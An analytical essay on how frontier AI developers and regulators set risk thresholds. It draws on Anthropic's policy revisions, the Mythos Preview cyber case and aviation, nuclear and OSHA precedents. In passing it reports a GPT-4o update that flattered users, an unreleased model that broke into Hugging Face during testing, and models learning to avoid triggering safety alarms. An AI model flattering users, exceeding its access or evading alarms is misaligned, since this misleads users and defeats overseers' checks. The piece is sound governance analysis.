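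A network can also represent abilities that tend to improve together. Suppose an attack has three steps, and analysts think the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. If the three uncertainties are independent, the overall chance of success averages 2.7%. If a model that is good at one step is good at all three, the average rises to 3.6%, and the probability of the worst case, a 40% chance at every step, rises from one in eight to one in two. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified.

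However, the network needs far more estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond, and someone has to keep the structure up to date. The proposal criticises company thresholds for treating risk as yes or no, but a rule that triggers a pause still needs a cut-off. The test result in the example would trigger a pause if the cut-off were 20%, but not if it were 30%. Jackson and colleagues accept that defining "intolerable" risk is a "societal, not statistical, challenge".

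### Can anyone prove an estimate wrong?

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are easier to test than verbal ones. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is compatible with almost any outcome. But if a company predicts a tenfold increase and nothing visible happens, researchers know they need to review the model.

This argument works for large effects in areas with good records. The $67.9 billion estimated by Anterola and colleagues is only about 14% of a baseline that researchers know only to within a factor of ten, so failing to see it in the totals would prove little. A survey repeated in the same way every year might detect a 14% rise even if its estimate of the total was wrong. Analysts would still have to work out how much of the rise was due to AI.

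For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is loose. At the usual 95% confidence level, thirty years without an attack would be compatible with a constant yearly chance of an attack of almost 10%, which is nearly a thousand times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

More detailed models don't solve this problem. Participants in the workshop warned that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They were more hopeful about comparing several simple models. Two models may disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, which helps a company choose between safeguards. A risk threshold requires the total, though, which these models estimate least reliably. The models may also leave out scenarios, so their estimates are closer to lower bounds, and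 a company needs an upper bound to show that its risk is below a limit.

### Do words avoid these judgements?

Kasirzadeh objects that companies set numerical cut-offs without rigorous justification. The first version of Anthropic's policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh asks why the cut-off should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and who has the authority to decide what a human life is worth. Without good answers, a company could argue for a higher cut-off so that its own system falls into a lower risk level.

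Defenders of numbers can reply that verbal thresholds only hide these judgements. A company that releases a model because the model doesn't give "significant" help still accepts some added chance of disaster, whether or not it calculates how much. Koessler and colleagues likewise argue that companies' current decisions settle hard moral questions implicitly. They conclude that the discussion should start early because choosing a number is difficult.

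The reply is convincing about values, because nobody can decide what counts as "severe" harm without some view of how many deaths or dollars matter, and people can challenge a figure more easily than an unstated view. It is less convincing about evidence. Suppose biologists agree that a company's model can do the work of a rare specialist. To turn this into a yearly probability of catastrophe, the company has to guess how many people would try, what else they would need and how many people would die. The probability is then less certain than the biologists' observation, but it may look more scientific. A company can reduce this problem by publishing the observation and each guess separately, as Anterola and colleagues did.

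### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, though they want companies to start experimenting with thresholds now. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how much benefit justifies a given harm, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain.

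They describe three ways regulators have chosen a level. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and a few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Driving is a poor comparison for AI because drivers choose to drive. As Jackson and colleagues point out, most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks don't choose the risk, and it mainly affects people other than the companies and governments that control it. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, but some of its benefits, such as scientific discoveries, are hard to price.

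A national regulator can't settle the matter alone, since people anywhere in the world can use a model or suffer from its misuse. Kasirzadeh warns that different national standards could cause conflict, and proposes international working groups that include ethicists, economists and AI researchers. One question for these groups would be how to value human life across regions.

Whoever sets the limit also needs a way to check companies' estimates. Koessler and colleagues say regulators may have to make their own estimates. Some participants in the workshop wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them. They agreed that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer to which it also sells services. They also supported sharing the main findings widely while giving only trusted bodies the detailed scenarios, which could help attackers. A government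 could still publish the level of risk it accepts, so that people outside those bodies could debate whether that level is too high.

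## Which kind of definition catches hazards nobody listed?

A government that publishes the level of risk it accepts still has to know which dangers to count. If nobody has thought of a danger, nobody has estimated its probability or written a test for it, so the estimate of total risk doesn't include it.

Tests can also miss hazards nobody listed. A virology test measures only how well a model answers virology questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its tests and user trials had looked good, but that none of its release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

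A broad qualitative definition could have covered the flattery. A rule against releasing models that "may seriously harm users" applies to any kind of serious harm, including kinds the drafter never imagined. But a developer who read that rule before training a model would not have learned from it to look for flattery.

### Three ways to miss a hazard

Most developers track two to four dangers, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Some hazards fit none of these categories. Suppose millions of people ask the same model one afternoon whether their bank is safe, and it wrongly tells them all that it isn't. They withdraw their money and the bank fails, even though nobody attacked anything and the model needed no unusual skill.

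In other cases the hazard is on the list but occurs in a way nobody expected. OpenAI already had cybersecurity thresholds when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, but the attack happened during testing and involved no criminal. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software people combine with it.

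A developer may also know about a hazard but have no threshold for it. The remedy is to set one. An unexpected route to harm instead requires more scenarios or broader wording, and a hazard outside every category requires an open-ended search.

### Few developers promise to search

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI checked twelve company frameworks for a commitment to search for unlisted hazards. One such method is open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for new dangers instead of checking it against a list. Eight of the twelve developers scored 0% on this criterion, and the other four scored 10%, the mark for a bare mention. Amazon and G42, for instance, suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, but neither describes a process for finding them.

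Most developers did little better on watching for new risks after release, where nine of the twelve scored 10% or less. Meta, which scored highest, describes periodic workshops on possible threats and allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it may miss models that can carry out only part of one.

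In an early version of its framework, OpenAI described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories. The current version has no such workstream and instead gives criteria for which risks to track, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. Requiring measurability keeps the thresholds usable, but a new hazard is likely to fail that criterion at first because nobody has yet built a way to measure it.

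The scores may miss searches for unlisted hazards that developers describe outside their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red teaming in research published in 2022. Its rewritten policy also treats the dangers it lists as a minimum, and requires the company's Risk Reports to explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. The company must therefore justify its list, but the policy doesn't require it to search for other hazards.

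### The cyber category that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had known about the danger of cyberattacks for years. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes its 2024 policy as saying that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The 2025 version described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about). But Anthropic had not decided where to set the threshold or what safeguards it should require.

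Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has four thresholds, for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. As Anterola and colleagues note, Anthropic dropped the cyber category without settling the question it had put off.

On the same day, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic ran 35 of the Cybench hacking exercises, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts.

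Anthropic learned more by trying Mythos Preview on real software. It built one test from flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. But the test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every successful attack used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the weaker Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before, apparently because it stopped wasting effort on flaws it could recognise but not exploit. A limit based on this score would have depended on which flaws the testers happened to include.

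Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to a few partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work.

### What governed the release

Anthropic states in the system card that its decision not to release the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low" for the dangers the policy covers. These statements can both be true because the policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms. But an official who looked only at the policy's thresholds would not have learned that Anthropic was unwilling to release the model.

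The decision therefore came from the company's own judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days before the announcement. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Version 3.1 clarified that the company may consider a pause even where its specific commitments don't call for one. The policy did not require this caution. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would not have crossed a cyber threshold, because there was none.

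Keeping the old category would not have changed this, since that category had no threshold or required safeguards either, but keeping it would have left the unfinished work visible.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* disputes the reading that the policy "failed to gate this release". The commenter takes Anthropic to mean that the model posed specific threats of a different kind from those the policy addresses. That may well be right, but it confirms that the policy did not cover the danger that mattered most to this release.

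Judgement filled the gap here, which is good evidence for leaving developers some discretion. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compares the decision with OpenAI's 2019 delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI acted on a general precaution, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic had seen what Mythos Preview could do. Neither company had a threshold to follow, and discretion led to an unnecessary delay for GPT-2 and what looks like a sensible restriction for Mythos Preview.

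Anthropic could also have written a cyber threshold, using words similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI's High threshold already covered a model that automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which closely matches Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview, although "operationally relevant" is vague.

Without a threshold, outsiders had little basis for predicting what would happen next. Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards, and it outlined some in the system card. For future public models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block plainly harmful requests, such as for computer worms, and in many or most cases also risky requests that have legitimate uses, such as for exploits. It did not specify how reliable the filters had to be.

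Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June. It kept another, Mythos 5, for vetted users and had no clear timeline for expanding access. The safeguards may have been good enough, but outsiders had no published threshold to check them against. The version of the policy that took effect in July still has no cyber threshold.

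The list also affects what Anthropic has to disclose. Under Version 3.4, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The rule covers only risks from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings or from automated research. If an internal model became far better at hacking but no more dangerous in those two respects, the rule would not require Anthropic to publish an analysis.

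### Categories that arrive late

OpenAI began tracking persuasion as a risk in 2023 and removed it from its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 but added a threshold for harmful manipulation, much the same category, only in September 2025. The hazard was already known, so the two developers evidently disagreed about whether it belonged on the list.

Google DeepMind broadened some of its older thresholds in the same revision. According to Stelling and colleagues, its earlier weapons thresholds referred to "dual-use scientific protocols", while the new ones refer to "uplift in reference scenarios". The new wording could more easily cover a model that helps someone obtain equipment or avoid detection, but not with a scientific protocol, as long as one of the scenarios includes that kind of help.

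In another threshold, Google DeepMind replaced "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The researchers lowered the company's marks because its definitions had become less precise. For weapons, broader wording may have been worth the loss of precision, because attackers can choose among many routes. The benefit of removing the figure for AI progress is less clear, since the old wording gave 2x only as an example.

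### Lists, searches and general duties

Lawmakers face the same choice between notice and coverage. California's SB 53 uses a closed list, so it doesn't cover an incident of an unlisted kind, however much harm the incident causes. One listed kind is a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

With a list, developers can see in advance which kinds of incident count. But if a criminal gang approves each step of an attack, the attack seems to fall outside the list's entry on cyberattacks, even if the damage exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold and the gang could not have succeeded without the model. A list can therefore include a hazard but leave out a likely way for it to happen.

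The EU's ban on certain AI practices is also a closed list. The European Commission considers every year whether to change it, but adding a practice takes new legislation.

The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models requires signatories to look for risks beyond those it lists. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use what they know about their own model and similar ones to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If they identify another systemic risk, they must set criteria for how much of it is acceptable. Anthropic had outside groups test Mythos Preview for all four listed risks, although its own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation.

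The weakness is that developers search for the risks themselves. A developer that searches carelessly will find fewer risks and have fewer criteria to meet, unless the EU's AI Office challenges its work.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to follow specific safety standards and also gives them a general duty to keep their workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The government enforces this duty where it has no specific standard. It has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it.

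Employers complain that they learn what the duty requires only when an inspector cites them. No standard covered work with killer whales, and SeaWorld made this argument after one killed a trainer there in 2010. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2014, reasoning that SeaWorld could have anticipated the measures the government wanted because it had taken similar precautions after earlier incidents.

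The complaint is stronger when the danger is a matter of degree. In 2019, the commission that reviews workplace citations threw out a case over a roofer who died after working in the heat. It found that the government had not proved that the heat was a hazard that day, and remarked that the case showed how difficult it was to deal with heat without a specific standard. A general duty not to release dangerous AI models would raise the same difficulty in deciding how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

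Such a duty would have fitted the case of Mythos Preview better than that of the bank run, because developers already recognised cyberattacks as a hazard and Anthropic could feasibly reduce the risk by restricting access. The duty covers only recognised hazards, so it makes up for a missing threshold but does little about dangers that nobody has noticed.

| Rule | Would it cover the bank run? | What could a developer know in advance? |
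|---|---|---|
| A fixed test of hacking or virology | No | The exact score that counts |
| California's list | No, because the incident is not of a listed kind | Which kinds of incident count |
| EU Code | Yes, if the developer's search finds the risk | That it has to search |
| General duty, as in US workplace law | Only once the developer or industry recognises the danger | That it must deal with known dangers, but not how far to go |
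| Limit on deaths or financial damage, with no list | Yes, if the damage is large enough | How much harm counts, but not what might cause it |

### Can a harm figure cover everything?

A numerical limit on deaths or damage can apply whatever the cause. California narrows its definition by attaching a list of causes to its figures. Anthropic's separate document for legal compliance uses a broader definition, which Anthropic quotes as covering "large-scale harm", "including but not limited to" more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damages, so a large enough bank run would count.

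However, the same definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and a developer can't foresee a bank run that it hasn't imagined. Developers therefore still need to search for unlisted hazards, and the figure only determines which of those they find are serious enough to matter.

If developers wait for harm to occur before acting, they may be too late to prevent more of it, particularly if people have already downloaded the model. Thresholds based on a single incident also miss harm that builds up slowly. If a model's bad advice contributed to 300 deaths in a year, one at a time, no incident would come close to a threshold of 50 deaths. Manipulation and flattery are likely to cause harm in this gradual way.

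Smaller incidents can provide some warning of hazards nobody listed. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate uses the number of event types seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. If a developer has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 of them are the only one of their type, the chance is about 12 in 200, or 6%. A developer could set a limit on this figure and hold back wider release while the estimate is above it.

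The estimate is reliable only if future incidents resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a much more capable model, and it doesn't indicate how severe the next surprise will be. It also depends on how the developer sorts incidents. If the developer files every wrong answer under "bad advice", a wrong answer that starts a bank run will count as a familiar type of incident.

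## Can words and numbers be combined?

Limits in words can cover hazards that nobody listed, while with numerical limits developers can know in advance exactly what counts as unacceptable, so a drafter may want to use both. Legal scholars have long studied a related choice. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) asked when lawmakers should decide what a law requires before people act, and when they should leave that decision to a court afterwards.

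### When to settle what a law means

Kaplow calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content in advance and a standard if a court does so later. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to write because lawmakers have to work out the right speed. Standards usually take more effort to use because each driver has to guess what "excessive" means and each judge has to decide.

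Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per case. The two cost the same at 100 cases. With 1,000 cases, the rule costs $20 million in total and the standard $101 million. With 20 cases, the rule costs $10.2 million and the standard $3 million.

Standards therefore work better than rules when conduct is rare, when it varies so much that each kind would need its own rule, or when it changes so fast that a rule goes out of date before many people have used it. Frontier model releases meet all three conditions, which is a good argument for Anthropic's decision to drop its prespecified tests.

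But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A court can't undo a pandemic, and a company may be unable to pay for the damage, so a ruling afterwards does little good. In the example, if a clear rule reduced the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would be worth $100 million, far more than lawmakers would save by writing a standard instead.

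Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when the detail is supplied. As a compromise, then, the law can stay general while an official decides what it means for a particular model before the developer releases it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a US bill of this kind, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The decision would come in time to prevent harm from a release, but the developer might already have spent heavily on training the model, so to plan, it would still need to know roughly what the official will accept.

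### One failure in a billion flight hours

Under US aviation rules, a failure that would cause a large aircraft to crash must be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines this as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived the number from accident records. Large aircraft were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing the risk equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The number therefore rests on a judgement that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than existing ones.

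To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion test hours without one. Nobody tests an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the parts instead. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one in a hundred failures of the first pump has a cause that also disables the second, such as contaminated fuel, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit of one in a billion.

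Because such calculations can go badly wrong, the FAA also requires in words that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer says that failure is. The FAA wrote this into the regulation itself in 2024. This requirement protects against a mistaken belief that one part will never fail, while combinations of failures are subject to the numerical limit.

Both protections depend on someone recognising that a failure would be catastrophic. Boeing put a malfunction of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, in a less serious category. The limit of one in a billion, though clear, therefore didn't apply, and Boeing let the software rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

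The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation limits rest on empirical data and well-understood ways of failing. AI has no comparable record and may fail in unprecedented ways. The assumption that failures are independent is also harder to justify for AI. If a developer uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, both are likely to miss the same errors, so multiplying their failure rates would make the system look much safer than it is. Unlike faulty aircraft parts, attackers also look for the conditions in which a safeguard fails.

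The requirement about single failures transfers to AI more easily than the number. A developer could promise never to rely on a single safeguard, such as a filter, to keep users from a dangerous ability. An assessor could check this without estimating a probability, but would still have to judge whether two safeguards are really separate.

### An aim in words with a number underneath

One of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The Commission set a numerical objective to test whether a plant meets this goal. For an average person living near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million.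 The Commission set a similar objective for cancer.

Even this was hard to apply, because analysts had to work out where radiation would go and who would breathe it. The Commission's staff later used simpler proxies, including a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance that a reactor's core is damaged. The verbal goal gives the purpose of the numbers, and the Commission can replace a bad proxy without changing the goal.

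The Commission uses the goals to guide its regulation. A plant doesn't have to close just because one estimate exceeds them, and it must follow detailed safety requirements even if its estimated risks are very low. Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to use risk estimates in much the same way for now.

Experience provides a rough check on the estimates. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. The American benchmark implies about two damaged cores in that time, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone damaged five. This gives analysts a reason to look for accidents they have left out, though it doesn't show that American estimates are wrong, because many of the reactors were outside the Commission's control.

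AI developers can't copy the 0.1% objective either. It limits the risk to people near a power plant, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere. Applied to all 340 million Americans, a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million would allow an average of 170 deaths a year. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1.7 million people has the same average. Few people would call that chance insignificant, so a percentage that is strict for a power plant can be too lax for AI.

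The bigger difference is in the evidence. Nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps and valves and can trace how a series of failures would damage a core. For AI-assisted biological attacks, nobody has measured most of the steps between a model's answer and a death. Ziosi and colleagues mention attempts to adapt methods from aviation and nuclear power to AI, but say that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

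### What the benzene case did for "significant"

In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but OSHA had not estimated how many workers the lower limit would save. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980. According to the lead opinion, OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure posed a "significant risk".

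The opinion explained the phrase with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and the opinion left OSHA to set the threshold between them, adding that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

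OSHA tried again in 1987, this time with figures. It estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 per 1,000 at 1 part per million. It again set the limit at 1 part per million. The remaining risk was ten times the court's example of a significant risk, but OSHA didn't think industry could feasibly go lower. The figures helped OSHA determine when it had to act, but not how much protection was enough. Similarly, the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks help determine when safeguards are needed, but not what standard those safeguards must meet.

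OSHA has since used a risk of one in a thousand as a benchmark for other substances. A vague standard can therefore become more precise as people apply it, but in the meantime workers spent years exposed to benzene at levels the old limit allowed. OSHA also had studies of people who had worked with benzene for decades, and could estimate the effect of low doses from the effect of higher ones, whereas there is no comparable group to study for an AI catastrophe.

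Developers could still borrow the method of giving clear cases on either side of the line. They might specify in a framework that raising novices' success rate on a laboratory task from 5% to 6% is not "significant uplift" but raising it from 5% to 50% is. This would stop a company from explaining away an extreme result, but it would not have settled the argument over the 2025 laboratory trial, whose results were much less clear.

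### A number that triggers an investigation

A framework can mention both numbers and words without connecting them. A sample policy published by METR, *Safety Security Framework*, defines its unacceptable tier as "a level of risk at which the risk would be unacceptable" without adequate protections. It says the company will consider test results, threat modelling, and the scale and probability of harm. These are reasonable factors, but the published principles include no threshold for any of them.

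OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine words and numbers more usefully, by setting a numerical trigger below a threshold written in words. OpenAI chooses test scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold, and a high score leads to a deeper investigation. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have "alert thresholds" that are supposed to be crossed before a model can reach a Critical Capability Level between rounds of testing.

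A crude test can work well as an alarm because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have crossed a dangerous threshold. The test flags 95 of them, but also 360 of the 900 harmless models.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model has crossed the threshold | 95 | 5 |
| Model has not crossed it | 360 | 540 |

Only 21% of the models that set off the alarm are dangerous (95 of 455), so the alarm would be a poor basis for banning models. But fewer than 1% of the models that don't set it off are dangerous (5 of 545), so a developer can reasonably skip the expensive trials for those. This explains why OpenAI uses low scores to help rule out danger but doesn't treat high scores as proof of it.

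Passing without an alarm is no longer reassuring if developers or models learn to avoid triggering one. If the alarm caught only half of the dangerous models, about 8.5% of the models that didn't trigger it would be dangerous.

METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for companies well behind the leaders, lets a company rely on low-cost tests while its models score "substantially lower" than both human experts and the frontier models of early 2024. This spares small companies unnecessary trials, but a company that adopted the policy would still have to choose a figure for "substantially".

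Alarms warn developers and give them a definite number to plan around, but they don't clarify the threshold above them. After an alarm, somebody still has to decide whether the model gives "meaningful" help. Alarms also stop being useful once every new model sets them off, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, so a developer needs a harder test ready before its models reach the top score on the current one.

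### How large should the margin be?

An alarm is useful only if it goes off early enough, so the gap between the alarm and the threshold has to cover both errors in the test and the progress a developer makes before testing again.

Anthropic's 2023 policy used this reasoning. It called for new tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and for a sixfold buffer. Even if effective compute grew the full fourfold between tests, a factor of 1.5 would remain as a margin for error.

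A developer can also build a safety margin into a test score. Suppose the danger is thought to begin at a score of 50 and each result has a standard error of 3 points. If the developer acts at 45, a model with a true score of 50 has only about a 5% chance of scoring below that threshold. If scores rise by 2 points a month and the developer tests every three months, the threshold should be 6 points lower, at 39, to allow for progress between tests.

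If progress becomes twice as fast, the developer has to lower the alarm to 33 or test twice as often. A fixed margin can become too small without anyone noticing, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast within a year. Tying the testing schedule to the current rate of progress would help, provided the developer notices in time that the rate has changed.

The calculation also assumes that 50 is the right threshold. A margin can allow for noise in a test, but not for a test that measures the wrong skill or misses a better way of using the model. When Anthropic dropped its buffer, one reason it gave was that this science is immature. That is a fair objection to claiming that six is the correct number, but a weaker one to having any margin, since a developer without one is in effect using a margin of zero.

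### The burden of proof and the date of the rules

In the benzene case, the government had to prove that the risk was significant, so missing evidence helped industry. When a developer must instead rule danger out, missing evidence leads to more caution, as it did when Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4.

The duty removes a company's reason to leave awkward questions unanswered, but it is uninformative when no feasible test could rule out the danger. When a test is feasible, developers can state in advance what result would be good enough. Anthropic did this for its trial with PhD biologists, and the trial gave a clear result.

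Fixing the test conditions in advance also limits how much a company can bias the evidence instead of the standard, because it can't choose the most convenient conditions after seeing the results. The main drawback is that a fixed test goes out of date.

Aviation has a useful compromise. A manufacturer applying to certify a large aircraft generally has to meet the safety rules in force on the day it applies, and the application is valid for five years. Regulators can keep improving the rules for later aircraft, and can impose special conditions on a design with unusual features. An AI developer could similarly fix a model's thresholds and tests for a period of months, starting when training begins. It could add tests if a new danger appeared but couldn't remove or loosen any until the next model. This would also prevent the kind of suspicion Anthropic raised when it rewrote its threshold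 for novel weapons.

### Choosing the reviewers

All these designs work better if someone outside the company checks the results. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that an outside reviewer can agree with the overall verdict and still identify weaknesses in the evidence. But most outside review still depends on companies' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by assessors they selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

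Governments have begun to act on this. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay these auditors, the Federation's complaint will still apply. Two other bills in Congress, like the MONITOR Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

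Independent reviewers remove some of the self-interest, but they still need a clear standard, because two honest auditors can disagree about what counts as "significant". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, with defining harms and acceptable risks first and independent verification third. That order makes sense, because an auditor can't verify that a risk is acceptable until somebody has defined acceptable risk.

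### A hazard scale set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have the government make that decision. The document names no author or issuing body, so its level of political support is unclear. Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

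The proposal is modeled on two existing scales, which combine words and numbers to very different degrees. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into categories by how far the consequences of an accident could reach, for instance whether they would be significant beyond the site. It also provides a table of quantities for each radioactive isotope, calculated from the dose people nearby would receive, so an operator can weigh its plutonium and look up the category.

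The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines its biosafety levels almost entirely in words. Level 1 is for microbes not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and Level 4 is for microbes that are often fatal and may have no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories have to assess the risk of their own work to choose a level. Scientists broadly agree on the level for most microbes because they know what diseases those microbes have caused.

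An AI scale would probably start out closer to the biosafety levels, because a model's abilities change with its tools, prompts and computing budget, while a gram of plutonium is equally radioactive in any laboratory. The agencies could give each level a written description, a few clear examples and tests with fixed conditions, then add numerical cut-offs as the evidence improves.

A common scale would remove several weaknesses of company frameworks. Two companies with equally capable models would have to apply the same safeguards, and neither could change the thresholds by itself. If the levels describe what a model can do rather than how it compares with other models, a company also couldn't argue that its model is harmless because a competitor has already released a similar one. Developers would know which protections to start building for the next level.

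But the proposal doesn't contain the scale. The agencies would have to decide what separates one level from the next, which the companies have struggled to do for three years. The scale would also leave out hazards such as flattery and manipulation unless the agencies added a way to cover dangers outside its three categories.

To enforce the safeguards, the proposal would station federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models. It compares them to the examiners who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners could watch tests as companies ran them instead of waiting months for a report. But access alone is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that Fed supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made sure it fixed them quickly enough. AI examiners would also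 need the power to stop a release and a definition of unacceptable risk clear enough to justify using that power.

Other countries may grade AI risks differently. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued in September by TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, has an appendix on principles for grading AI safety risks. It is the third version in three years. An American scale might need revising just as often, and the agencies would have to say which version applies to a model already in training.
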